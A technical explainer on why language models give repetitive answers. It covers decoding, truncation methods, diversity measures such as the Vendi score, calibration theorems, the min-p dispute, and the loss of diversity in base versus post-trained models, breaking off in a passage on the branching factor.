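# Low output diversity in language models: its causes, and methods for covering the space of admissible answers

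## How a language model spreads probability over whole answers

Low output diversity is the tendency of large language models to give the same few answers to a question that has many good ones. Researchers also call it mode collapse, because the outputs concentrate on one or a few modes, or peaks, of the probability distribution. Other admissible answers, meaning complete outputs that would also meet the request, hardly ever appear. The problem affects people who use models for brainstorming, fiction, synthetic data or random choices.

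In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world. The vast majority of replies were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without a user's chat history in the input. Someone who asked only once would see nothing wrong with that answer. In a conference talk on *SimpleStrat*, a method for getting more varied answers, the presenters had a model play rock paper scissors and got rock in 99 games out of 100. Another 100 games produced 88 rocks, one paper and two invalid replies, including "Ready Infectowania". For *Stochastic Streets* (2026), researchers at Universidad Politécnica de Madrid explicitly asked six models for uniformly random street addresses in Amsterdam, Madrid, Paris and Rome, 1,000 times per city and model, and still found strong bias.

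Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions from real users. They took 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 that allow many good replies. These queries make up the Infinity-Chat dataset. For 100 of them, which people had checked, the team collected 50 answers per query from each of more than 70 models.

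The comparison of answers used embeddings. A separate network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are, with 1 meaning the same direction and values close to 0 meaning unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one query was above 0.8. The averages between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the Qwen models produced the same sentence, word for word, when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

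A similarity of 0.8 is less alarming than it looks. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the original answers from 43 of the models to measure the similarity of answers that share a prompt but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed 0.8. Two texts that answer the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length, all of which affect the embedding. A real effect remains, since the same-prompt pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. But neither team has a usable set of human answers to the same prompts, so this test can't yet show how much more alike the models are than people.

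### From tokens to whole answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. A program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

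The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, by the chain rule of probability. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ:

p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

For example, suppose the prompt is "Name a dessert", every answer has two tokens, and the model can produce only the nine paths below.

| First token | Second token | Probability of the whole answer | Admissible? |
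|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate (0.50) | cake (0.50) | 0.250 | yes |
| chocolate (0.50) | mousse (0.40) | 0.200 | yes |
| chocolate (0.50) | milk (0.10) | 0.050 | no |
| apple (0.40) | pie (0.90) | 0.360 | yes |
| apple (0.40) | crumble (0.08) | 0.032 | yes |
| apple (0.40) | juice (0.02) | 0.008 | no |
| lemon (0.10) | tart (0.70) | 0.070 | yes |
| lemon (0.10) | sorbet (0.20) | 0.020 | yes |
| lemon (0.10) | juice (0.10) | 0.010 | no |

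The rule for picking tokens is called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which here always gives "chocolate cake". It misses the most probable whole answer, "apple pie", at 0.36, because "apple" is only the second most probable first token. With nine paths, one can check them all to find the most probable answer. This is impractical for real answers because every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with length, as Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*. The usual approximation is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers at each step and tends to end with several near-copies of one sentence.

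Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. With the probabilities left alone, it reproduces the table: in the long run 36% of the answers are apple pie. This is worth keeping in mind, because it is tempting to blame the random draw for the repetition. A sampler that draws faithfully from a lopsided distribution will repeat itself, and it is working correctly when it does. (Models that reason before answering, as GPT-5.5 does by default, complicate the sum but not the principle. The probability of "Valparaíso" is then a total over all the reasoning texts that could come before it.)

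Temperature is the standard way to change the spread. The program divides every token's score by a number *T* before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to 1. A *T* above 1 flattens the distribution and a *T* below 1 sharpens it; as *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. At *T* = 2, the first-token probabilities in the example change from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. This makes lemon desserts more likely, but also lemon juice, which is not a dessert.

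Truncation is meant to deal with the juice. It discards low-ranked tokens before the draw, and the common variants differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 2, the example loses "lemon" at the first step, and with it two good desserts.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9, "lemon" goes again, and so does "crumble", since "pie" reaches 0.9 alone.
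- Min-p keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, "lemon" survives, but so do "chocolate milk" and "lemon juice", while "crumble" just misses the cut.

None of these settings keeps all six desserts and drops all three drinks. Each rule assumes that the good tokens end after a fixed number of tokens, after a fixed share of probability, or at a fixed distance below the most probable token. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute this failure to poor order calibration (bad tokens ranked above good ones) and poor shape calibration (good tokens with very unequal probabilities).

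Jiang and colleagues ran their main test with top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1. When they reran it with min-p at 0.1 and temperature 2, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this shows little about decoding in general, because a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found no gain in diversity from min-p.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In the second, called post-training, developers train the base model further on demonstrations, human preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant or a reasoner. The arithmetic above holds for both base and post-trained models, though the numbers in the table can differ greatly between them. GPT-5.5 and the other chatbots in the opening examples are post-trained.

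### Counting the answers

Banayeeanzade and colleagues define validity as the total probability that the model assigns to V, the set of admissible answers. In the dessert example, the number of admissible answers, |V|, is six. The three drinks are not in V and have a total probability of 0.068, so validity is 1 − 0.068 = 0.932.

For diversity, set the inadmissible answers aside and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. Then compute the entropy H of what is left: the sum of −p × ln p over the admissible answers. Entropy by itself is hard to read, but its exponential has a plain meaning, the effective number of options. If it comes to 3, the distribution is as spread out as one with three equally likely answers. Diversity is this number as a share of all the admissible answers:

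diversity = exp(H) / |V|

The six desserts have an effective number of 4.2, so their diversity is 0.71. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the effective number to 5.3 and diversity to 0.88 but lowers validity to 0.84, which is the usual tradeoff.

Rock paper scissors looks much worse. If the model played rock in 99 of 100 games and made another legal move in the remaining one, the effective number is 1.06 out of 3, a diversity of 0.35. The lowest possible diversity with three options is a third, so 0.35 is close to the minimum. The same figure would be quite good for a question with a thousand good answers.

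The effective number can also mislead when reported alone. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues showed that 25 models' metaphors for time fell into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers with metaphors for time from 15 mostly newer models and had another model label what each compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) were both more common than the weaver (13.6%), and there were many rarer images, such as glaciers and candles. The effective number was 6.2, which suggests variety, but some answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86, and 85.1% used the river. A value near 2 can mean two equally common answers or, as here, one dominant answer and many rare ones, so the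 share of the most common answer should be reported with it.

Coverage is the fraction of admissible answers that appear in a set of outputs, so it depends on the number of outputs drawn. Ten draws from the dessert table contain an average of 3.8 of the six desserts, a coverage of 63%. More draws would raise coverage without changing diversity.

These definitions all need a list of the admissible answers, and for a poem or a business idea there is no such list. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, got around this with an idea borrowed from ecology, where the exponential of entropy measures how many species a habitat effectively has. Their score takes *n* outputs and any function that rates the similarity of two items, with 1 for an item compared with itself. (The function must also satisfy a technical condition, positive semidefiniteness, which the cosine of embeddings meets.)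 One puts the ratings into an *n* by *n* table K, computes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/*n*, which are never negative and add up to 1, and treats them like probabilities:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all the outputs are the same, the score is 1. If they have nothing in common, it is *n*. Partly similar outputs score somewhere in between. Two answers with a similarity *s* give the eigenvalues (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2, so at *s* = 0.7 the score is about 1.5. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a similarity of roughly 0.7 for answers with different ideas, so under that embedding a river and a thief would count as about one and a half metaphors. A similarity function that compared only the ideas would count two, so the quality of the score depends on the function used.

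The Vendi Score also doesn't measure quality, so a hundred strings of unrelated gibberish would score very high. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using a separate quality measure alongside it. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores with an adjustable order. Low orders respond more to rare items, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates.

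### Different words, same answer

Different strings can express the same answer. "Rock!", "Sure, Rock!" and "rock" are all the same move in rock-paper-scissors. Ippolito and colleagues give an example from captions for a photograph of a bus, where beam search returned "A bus is stopped at a bus stop" and "A bus is parked at a bus stop" as separate results. Answers that start with the same words can also differ in content. Banayeeanzade and colleagues mention a set of GPT-4 stories of which 59% begin with "Once upon a time", but stories with that opening can still have different plots.

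Many older measures count distinct n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words, so they mostly measure differences in wording. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct meanings instead. It treats two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as different. The team judged 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. The classifier sorts ten answers per prompt into groups, and the score is the number of groups.

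Leading models of the time did poorly among the 20 tested. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, averaged 6.74 but scored lower than GPT-4o when quality was also counted. In a small human comparison, the researchers wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though everyone involved worked or studied at the same university. The classifier agreed with human judgement on only 79% of held-out pairs, so small gaps between models mean little.

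Average similarity between embeddings, the measure used in *Artificial Hivemind*, is also meant to capture meaning, but does so rather poorly. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built collections of 10,000 items that varied in only one property at a time: the number of kinds of item, how evenly the items were spread across kinds, or how far apart the kinds were. They then tested whether each of 21 measures ranked the collections correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others on all three properties, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy did best overall, followed by the Vendi score. On real sentences from Wikipedia, no measure was reliable for all three properties, and the ranking of measures depended somewhat on the embedding model, so any single diversity figure for open-ended text should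 be treated with some suspicion.

### What a good spread would be

Complaints about low diversity reflect at least three different goals, and a method can meet one while failing another.

One possible target is a uniform spread, where every admissible answer should be equally likely. A user wants this from a die roll or a random city. The formula exp(H)/|V| is based on this target and reaches 1 only when all the answers have equal probability. Banayeeanzade and colleagues explicitly assume that all valid responses are equally preferred.

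Another goal is to match the distribution in human text. Anyone who simulates survey respondents or invents names for a novel set in Ohio needs answers to be as common or rare as they are among people, so a uniform model would serve them badly. Under this goal, the river metaphors may not be a failure. Schaeffer and colleagues note that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does it four times out of five could be either collapsed or faithful to human writing. We would need a sample of human metaphors to tell which. People also aren't very good at uniform randomness, and the *SimpleStrat* slides note that humans aren't random.

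Someone who is brainstorming, or a tester who wants to try every case, needs a set that contains every answer once and doesn't care about probabilities. Independent draws are an inefficient way to build this set. On average, even a uniform sampler over six desserts needs 14.7 draws to produce all six, and its first ten draws contain about five different desserts. A model could instead list all six in one reply. That list would only help someone who asked for one random dessert if something then drew from it fairly.

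Which goal a tester can check depends on the information available. When the true distribution and the model's probabilities are both known, *SimpleStrat* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When the admissible answers are known but the model's probabilities are unavailable, it measures coverage, and for open-ended writing it measures distance between embeddings. Embedding distance does not directly test any of the three goals, because it shows that outputs differ but not whether they differ in the right proportions or include everything they should.

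Some questions call for almost no spread. In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) compare "What is the fastest land animal?" with "Name a land animal". A model should put nearly all its probability on one answer to the first and range widely on the second, so a method that widens the spread for every question would improve the second and harm the first. They treat sameness on creative tasks and varied but false replies on factual ones as the same kind of error, a spread of the wrong size for the question. To test for it, they wrote 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one plainly allows more answers than the other, and checked whether a model's measured spread was larger for that one. Across five small open models, the best measure for each got between 60% and 75% of the pairs right, where guessing would get half. Some of the errors come from flaws in the measures, so the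 models may be better than these scores suggest. Size did not help, as the smallest of the three Qwen3 models beat the largest on seven of the eight measures.

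## Naming a state and writing random digits: why temperature and truncation fall short

Top-k, top-p and min-p failed on the dessert table only because none of them kept the right number of tokens at every step. The drinks always ranked last, so a filter that kept three tokens at the first step and two at the second would have removed them all, and a high temperature could then have evened out the desserts.

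Real distributions can be worse, because good and bad tokens may alternate all the way down the ranking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define two separate faults. They call a next token valid if at least one admissible answer starts with the text so far plus that token. A distribution is *order calibrated* if every valid token has at least as much probability as every invalid one. It is *shape calibrated* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of admissible answers that start with it. The dessert table passes the first test and fails the second, which would require a third for each first token and a half for each dessert after it. (Neither definition has to do with the more common sense of calibration, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.)

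A better cutoff can help a great deal if only the shape of the distribution is wrong. But if the model ranks some bad tokens above good ones, no cutoff can keep all the good tokens and drop all the bad ones, even if it keeps a different number of tokens at each step.

### Testing the order in a story

Nobody can list all the valid tokens for a story. To approximate them, the team forced the model to continue with a chosen token, let it finish the text by greedy decoding, and had a judge model, Qwen3.5-35B, score the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality. The token counted as valid if the scores passed a threshold of 9.

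In one example, the same Qwen model has started a very short story with "In", and its most likely next token is "2045". The token at rank 201 leads to a story about a baker in Obsidian City who sells "loaves of warm silence", and the token at rank 10,002 leads to one about the last human in Eco-Station 42, watering a fern. Both stories scored 10. But the token at rank 208 led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7, and the token at rank 508 put a Chinese word into an English sentence, which scored 5. Any cutoff that keeps the token at rank 10,002 also keeps these two.

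A cutoff's precision is the fraction of kept tokens that are valid, and its recall is the fraction of valid continuations that remain reachable. As the cutoff moved down to rank 80,000 in a story, precision dropped sharply near the top of the list, while recall rose slowly and was still rising far down it.

They then did this for three tokens in a row. At each step they tried every tenth token among the top 1,000, which gives 100 candidates per step and a million branches. They repeated the sweep ten times, with random prompts from NoveltyBench and random starting points. Even with the best possible cutoffs, there was a tradeoff between precision and recall at the first step, and it got worse at the second and third. The labels may explain part of this worsening, because a token counted as valid if any completion below it passed, and a first-step token has up to 10,000 completions below it,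 while a third-step token has one.

The study covers 14 models. Across nine sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, larger models had slightly better curves overall, but with precision fixed at 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

To measure how the lost tokens affected diversity, the team built an oracle filter, which samples only from tokens already labelled valid. They applied it to the first two tokens, then let the model continue normally. For each ordinary method, they searched over temperatures and cutoff settings and reported the most diverse result with a validity of at least 0.8.

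| Method | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Min-p | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.16 |
| Top-p | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.13 |
| No filter | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

Embedding diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between outputs, and Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences they share. The oracle scores best on both, although it intervenes in only two tokens. However, the spreads are wide, and the oracle is only slightly better than top-k on Self-BLEU.

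Three of the authors rated 100 outputs by hand, and the judge's labels agreed with human ratings 80.9% of the time. That is respectable, but errors at this rate can make a good ranking look bad. Suppose the top 100 tokens were all valid and the next 900 all invalid. A judge that erred at random one time in five would reject 20 of the first group and accept 180 of the second. A cutoff at rank 100 would then appear to have 80% precision and only 31% recall, even though the ranking was perfect. Some of the measured disorder is therefore probably noise, and the same errors affect the oracle filter. Still, the Eco-Station story and several others from deep in the list are plainly fine.

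Greedy completion looks like a smaller problem. To check whether tokens were failing only because the single most likely continuation was poor, the team repeated the labelling with ten sampled completions per token, and the curves barely changed.

If the aim is to predict what a user sees, I would worry more about the definition of precision. It counts tokens and ignores their probabilities, so a bad token with a one-in-a-million chance lowers precision as much as a bad token ranked at the top. Ordinary samplers draw tokens in proportion to their probability, so a long tail of very unlikely bad tokens harms their output less than these curves suggest.

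### Small losses at every step

An answer has many tokens, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove two theorems about how the losses add up.

The first concerns order. Assume that the decoder picks uniformly among the tokens it keeps. The validity of whole answers is then the product of the average precisions at each step, and the share of admissible answers still reachable is the product of the average recalls. Call a step hard if any cutoff with a small precision loss, at most η, must have a recall loss of at least ρ. (Both losses are negative logarithms, so a loss of 0.05 means a precision of about 95%.) If an answer has *m* hard steps and the decoder must reach a validity of at least 1 − δ, then

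recall ≤ exp(−ρ × (*m* − ln(1/(1 − δ)) / η))

whenever the bracket is positive. For example, take 50 hard steps with η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, and demand 90% validity. At most two steps can exceed the allowed precision loss before the budget runs out. Each of the other 48 drops at least 9.5% of the remaining admissible answers, so less than 1% stay reachable. The same limit on reachable answers binds a method that lists the branches of a truncated tree instead of sampling from it.

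This argument depends on hard steps being common. The evidence that they are comes from sweeps only three tokens deep, with the noisy labels described above.

The second theorem grants the model a perfect order and shows that temperature still fails. It needs stronger assumptions:

- All admissible answers have the same length, and the number of valid next tokens depends only on the position.
- The valid tokens occupy the top ranks.
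- Probability falls geometrically with rank, so each token has a fixed fraction *q* of the probability of the one above it. Temperature changes *q* and nothing else.

Let *m* now be the number of positions with at least two valid tokens. If validity is at least 1 − ε, then diversity is at most exp(−*m* × c(ε)), where c(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε goes to zero.

The case of two valid tokens per position shows why. The invalid tokens start at the third rank and have a total probability of *q*². For 99% validity, *q*² can be at most 0.01, so *q* is at most 0.1, and the second valid token is at most a tenth as likely as the first. The effective number of options is then at most 1.36 out of 2. Over ten such positions, it is at most 21 out of 1,024 admissible answers, a diversity of 0.02. As validity approaches 1, the second token's probability approaches 0, and diversity falls toward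 1/1,024, or about 0.001, the score of a model that always gives the same answer.

The theorem depends on the assumption that probabilities decline geometrically. This assumption rules out a model that gives ten digits a tenth each and everything else almost nothing, which would have nearly perfect validity and diversity at once. The team fitted curves to scores from three models and found a roughly linear fall at the top, which the softmax turns into a geometric one, followed by a much slower decline. They present the exact form as a convenient approximation. The theorem explains why raising the temperature doesn't fix a steep distribution, but not why the distribution is steep.

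### States and digits

Two small tasks need no judge, because the admissible answers are known. In one, the model must name a random US state. In the other, it must write a few random digits, sometimes with a constraint on their sum. The team fed every admissible answer through the model and computed each answer's exact probability at each temperature.

Olmo-3-7B-Instruct wrote lists of two, three and four digits. Longer lists had a worse tradeoff between validity and diversity, as the second theorem predicts, and a constraint on the sum worsened it further. A few of the 1,000 possible lists of three digits were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. Raising the temperature moved some probability to the rare lists, but moved more to inadmissible outputs.

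Another experiment supplied a new filter with the true number of valid tokens at each step, but not their identities. The filter kept that many tokens from the top of the ranking. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this solved the state task, with validity and diversity both reaching 1. The model had already ranked the valid tokens first, and top-k, top-p and min-p had failed because they cut the ranking in the wrong place.

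On the digit task, the same hint did not give Llama high diversity, so the order must have been partly wrong as well. Results varied by model, and across four model families the hint often brought unconstrained digits close to the ideal point but fell clearly short when the sum was constrained. This makes sense because, if three digits may sum to at most 5, a first digit of 7 leaves no valid completion, and to rank 7 below 3 the model has to do arithmetic on digits it hasn't written yet.

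Both tasks are toy problems, as the team acknowledges, but they show that the two faults can occur separately and that at least one of them occurs even when the instructions are about as clear as they can be.

### Where the mixed tail comes from

Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not determine what causes the faults. Post-training may be one cause, since it can change both the steepness and the ranking. Two older explanations concern how any language model computes and learns its probabilities.

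The first is the softmax bottleneck. A model summarises the text so far in one hidden vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and has one fixed vector for each token in a much larger vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden vector. Yang and colleagues proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) that if the hidden vector has too few dimensions for the variety of next-token distributions in a language, the model must get the distribution wrong in some context, whatever its parameters.

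*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) examines which contexts cause this problem. The paper's poster uses a text about a jester who debates whether to bow to the king or the woman first, which stops after "decided on the". The next word should be "king" or "woman", each with a probability of about 0.4. The example output for GPT-2 gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, followed by "queen" at 0.2 and "man" at 0.1.

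The reason is geometric. As *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) also explains, the vectors for king, queen, man and woman form a parallelogram. If it is exact, the vectors for king and woman have the same sum as those for queen and man, and so do the scores. After the softmax this becomes

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

If the left side is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, then the probabilities of "queen" and "man" must sum to at least 0.8, and the four words would total at least 1.6, which is impossible. If the model gives "king" and "woman" equal probability, it can give them at most 0.25 each, and the two wrong words then get just as much. This order fault follows directly from the architecture.

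Later work suggests that the bottleneck is less of a hard limit than it seemed. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a hidden vector of only two numbers can give the most probable next token its correct probability, for any vocabulary size, and focuses instead on whether training can find such solutions. The proof doesn't refute the jester example, because it allows token vectors to be anywhere, while the example depends on where training puts them.

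Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the limit on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. For about 84,000 contexts, he compared the models' distributions with the actual frequencies of next tokens in the data. He then fitted a table of scores directly to those frequencies, with the same kind of limit on dimensions but without a transformer to produce the hidden vectors. The table matched the frequencies far more closely than any trained model did, so the limit alone can't explain the models' errors. It might constrain models more over the hundreds of billions of contexts in real training, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still lists the bottleneck as a partial handicap in practice. Izzo also found that models do poorly on frequent contexts with many different continuations in the data, which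 closely resemble questions with many good answers.

The other explanation is smoothing. Older n-gram models predicted the next word from counts of short word sequences, and most sequences had a count of zero. The usual training loss becomes infinite if a word with zero probability appears, so developers gave every word a little probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, showed the side effect in a model based on five-word sequences. Its text was locally coherent without smoothing but nonsense with uniform smoothing. Once the sampler draws a word that never followed the previous ones in training, the model has no counts for the new sequence either, so the sampler draws the next word from the added probability alone.

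On this view, a neural model's distribution also includes some filler probability, which truncation is meant to remove. This explains the junk in the tail well, but it doesn't explain why Eco-Station 42 is also in the tail.

### The dispute over min-p

Much of the work on these problems has sought a better truncation cutoff. The best-known recent candidate is min-p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) argued for it because its cutoff adapts to the model's confidence, excluding more tokens when one dominates and fewer when many are plausible.

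The min-p paper reports much higher benchmark accuracy with min-p than with top-p at high temperatures. With Mistral 7B at temperature 2, accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 26.3% with min-p and 6.5% with top-p. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, min-p scored 18.4% and top-p 0.7% at temperature 1.5, though both scored about 35% at temperature 0.7. Min-p clearly limits the damage from a high temperature. Someone who only wants correct answers can avoid that damage by not raising the temperature, so the case for min-p depends on whether a higher temperature increases diversity.

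To evaluate min-p, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B, and 54 valid responses remained after attention checks. They concluded that min-p was better in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the data and found that the original paper had omitted a third of the scores, those for plain sampling without truncation. Nguyen and colleagues had also pooled all settings into one statistical test, including a condition with top-p at 0.1, which permits hardly any variety.

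Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with both plain sampling and top-p, at three temperatures, for quality and for diversity. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of these 12 tests. After the standard correction for multiple tests, the only significant result was for quality at temperature 3. They also ran GSM8K on 18 models with 31 temperatures and six cutoff settings for each truncation method. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post on the dispute that, with equal tuning, the method made little difference for 15 models and top-p was better for the other three. A second run with a different prompt format favoured min-p for two models.

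Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores, ran a second human study and kept their conclusion. The critics argued that the second study contradicted that conclusion, because min-p led only at settings where it scored lower than it could have at others.

I think the critics are right about the statistics, but neither side has much evidence about diversity. Accuracy on GSM8K can't measure diversity, because each maths problem has one correct answer. In the first human study, everyone rated the same three stories for a given setting, so adding raters wouldn't show whether another three stories would be as varied. The oracle table above gives better evidence because it uses 1,000 outputs per setting and a search over temperatures for every method. In that table, min-p came between top-k and top-p.

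*Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, criticises top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature and proposes a new rule that sets the cutoff using relative differences between scores. This rule may well choose a better cutoff, but it still only truncates a ranked list, so it can't correct a bad ranking.

### Words that people choose and filters remove

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truncation would have allowed each token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles, using five open models. The median human token was the model's first or second choice, but the average rank was between 50 and 155, because writers sometimes choose tokens that the model ranks very low. Top-k excluded 18% of the human tokens at *k* = 10 and 8% at *k* = 50, and top-p at 0.9 also excluded 8%. If exclusions were independent,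 a rate of 8% would leave only about a fifth of 20-token human sentences reachable, but exclusions probably cluster, so the true share may differ.

In the team's comparison of filters, top-p at 0.9 kept 92% of the probability on average and excluded 8.8% of tokens in human-written text. People therefore chose from the discarded tail about as often as the model's probabilities would predict. The exclusion rate is mostly a consequence of truncation, not evidence that models underrate human choices in general. The kinds of words excluded are more informative. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, top-k filtering with *k* = 10 excluded 42.4% of tokens from content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12.0% of those from function words, such as "the" and "of".

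Hewitt and colleagues proposed filters with a probability floor, which fare better here. One of them, epsilon sampling, drops tokens below a fixed probability unless none would remain. At a floor of 0.0003 it excluded 4.2% of human-written tokens, half as many as top-p at 0.9, while keeping about as many candidate tokens on average (91 against 86). A floor lets in many tokens when the distribution is flat and few when one token dominates. Garcés Arias and colleagues did not rate the quality of text generated this way or test min-p.

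Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, studied less common words. They drew 100 words, including "crimson", "lax" and "saddened", from ranks 10,000 to 40,000 in a web frequency list, and found ten passages for each in books published before 1919. Their Word Coverage Score is the share of these 1,000 passages in which the filter would keep every token of the author's word. At default or recommended settings, the six models they list scored between 0.06 and 0.23. Depending on the model, the filter would have excluded between 22% and 57% of the words in all ten of their passages.

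Awad and colleagues call such words erased and regard their figures as a lower bound, since a word can pass the filter and still be much rarer than in human writing. "Erased" seems too strong for a result from ten passages of century-old prose. The test also looks only at places where an author chose an uncommon word, and in most of those places other words would have worked. Replacing "crimson" with "scarlet" leaves the story intact, so the score measures the range of a model's vocabulary better than the range of its answers.

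## Models before and after post-training: where diversity is lost

Truncation removes words that a model could have produced, but even before post-training, the model may already have learned a narrower distribution than that of its training text. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, looked for this gap in Pythia, OLMo and GPT-Neo, three open model families with public training data. The models in their main tests are all base models with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, so post-training can't explain the results.

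### What base models already miss

Wu and Farnia took passages from the training text and used the first three tokens of each as a prefix and the next two as its continuation. Each model then continued the same prefixes. Because each passage supplies only one real continuation, they could not measure the spread for each prefix separately, so they applied a conditional form of the Vendi score to 20,000 pairs at once. This score subtracts the entropy of the prefixes from that of the pairs and takes the exponential of the difference, which gives an effective number of continuations that excludes the variety of the prefixes.

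| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Plain sampling | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Top-p at 0.9 (nucleus sampling) | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

Plain sampling is the fairest test because it draws from the model's own distribution without a filter. Its output is less diverse than the training text by 12% for OLMo and 8% for the other two models. Greedy decoding is less diverse by about a third, but much of that gap comes from always taking the top token.

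Counts of country names also showed the gap. The effective number of countries named was 54.4 in OLMo's training continuations and 41.9 under plain sampling. With greedy decoding, the UK and the United States each accounted for about 20% of the mentions, compared with 8.4% and 4.3% in the training text.

The gap also appeared in models of up to 7 billion parameters and in longer texts, though its size varied. For OLMo with plain sampling, it was 6% for 64-token continuations of 8-token prefixes, but 1.5% for 16-token continuations of 32-token prefixes. Raising the temperature to about 1.9 brought OLMo's entropy up to the level of the training text, but about 7% of the probability then fell outside the estimated range of real continuations.

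Many of the passages come from the middle of a document, but the model sees only the first few tokens of the passage, and this mismatch may explain some of the gap.

Random errors in the probabilities a model learns also make it more repetitive on average, even if they favour no particular word. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the chance that two independent draws match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. If two words are equally common in some context, this chance is 0.5. A model trained on limited data might instead learn 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.6, and either way the chance of a match rises to 0.52.

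Systematic errors can also make a model's output too varied, as when a model that starts with nearly equal probabilities for all tokens is trained on too little data. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small transformers from scratch on samples of an artificial language with known probabilities. The models' output was too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too repetitive at most others.

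### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared models before and after post-training. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of next tokens per step, averaged over the answer. If H is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers and N is the number of tokens in an answer, then

branching factor = exp(H / N)

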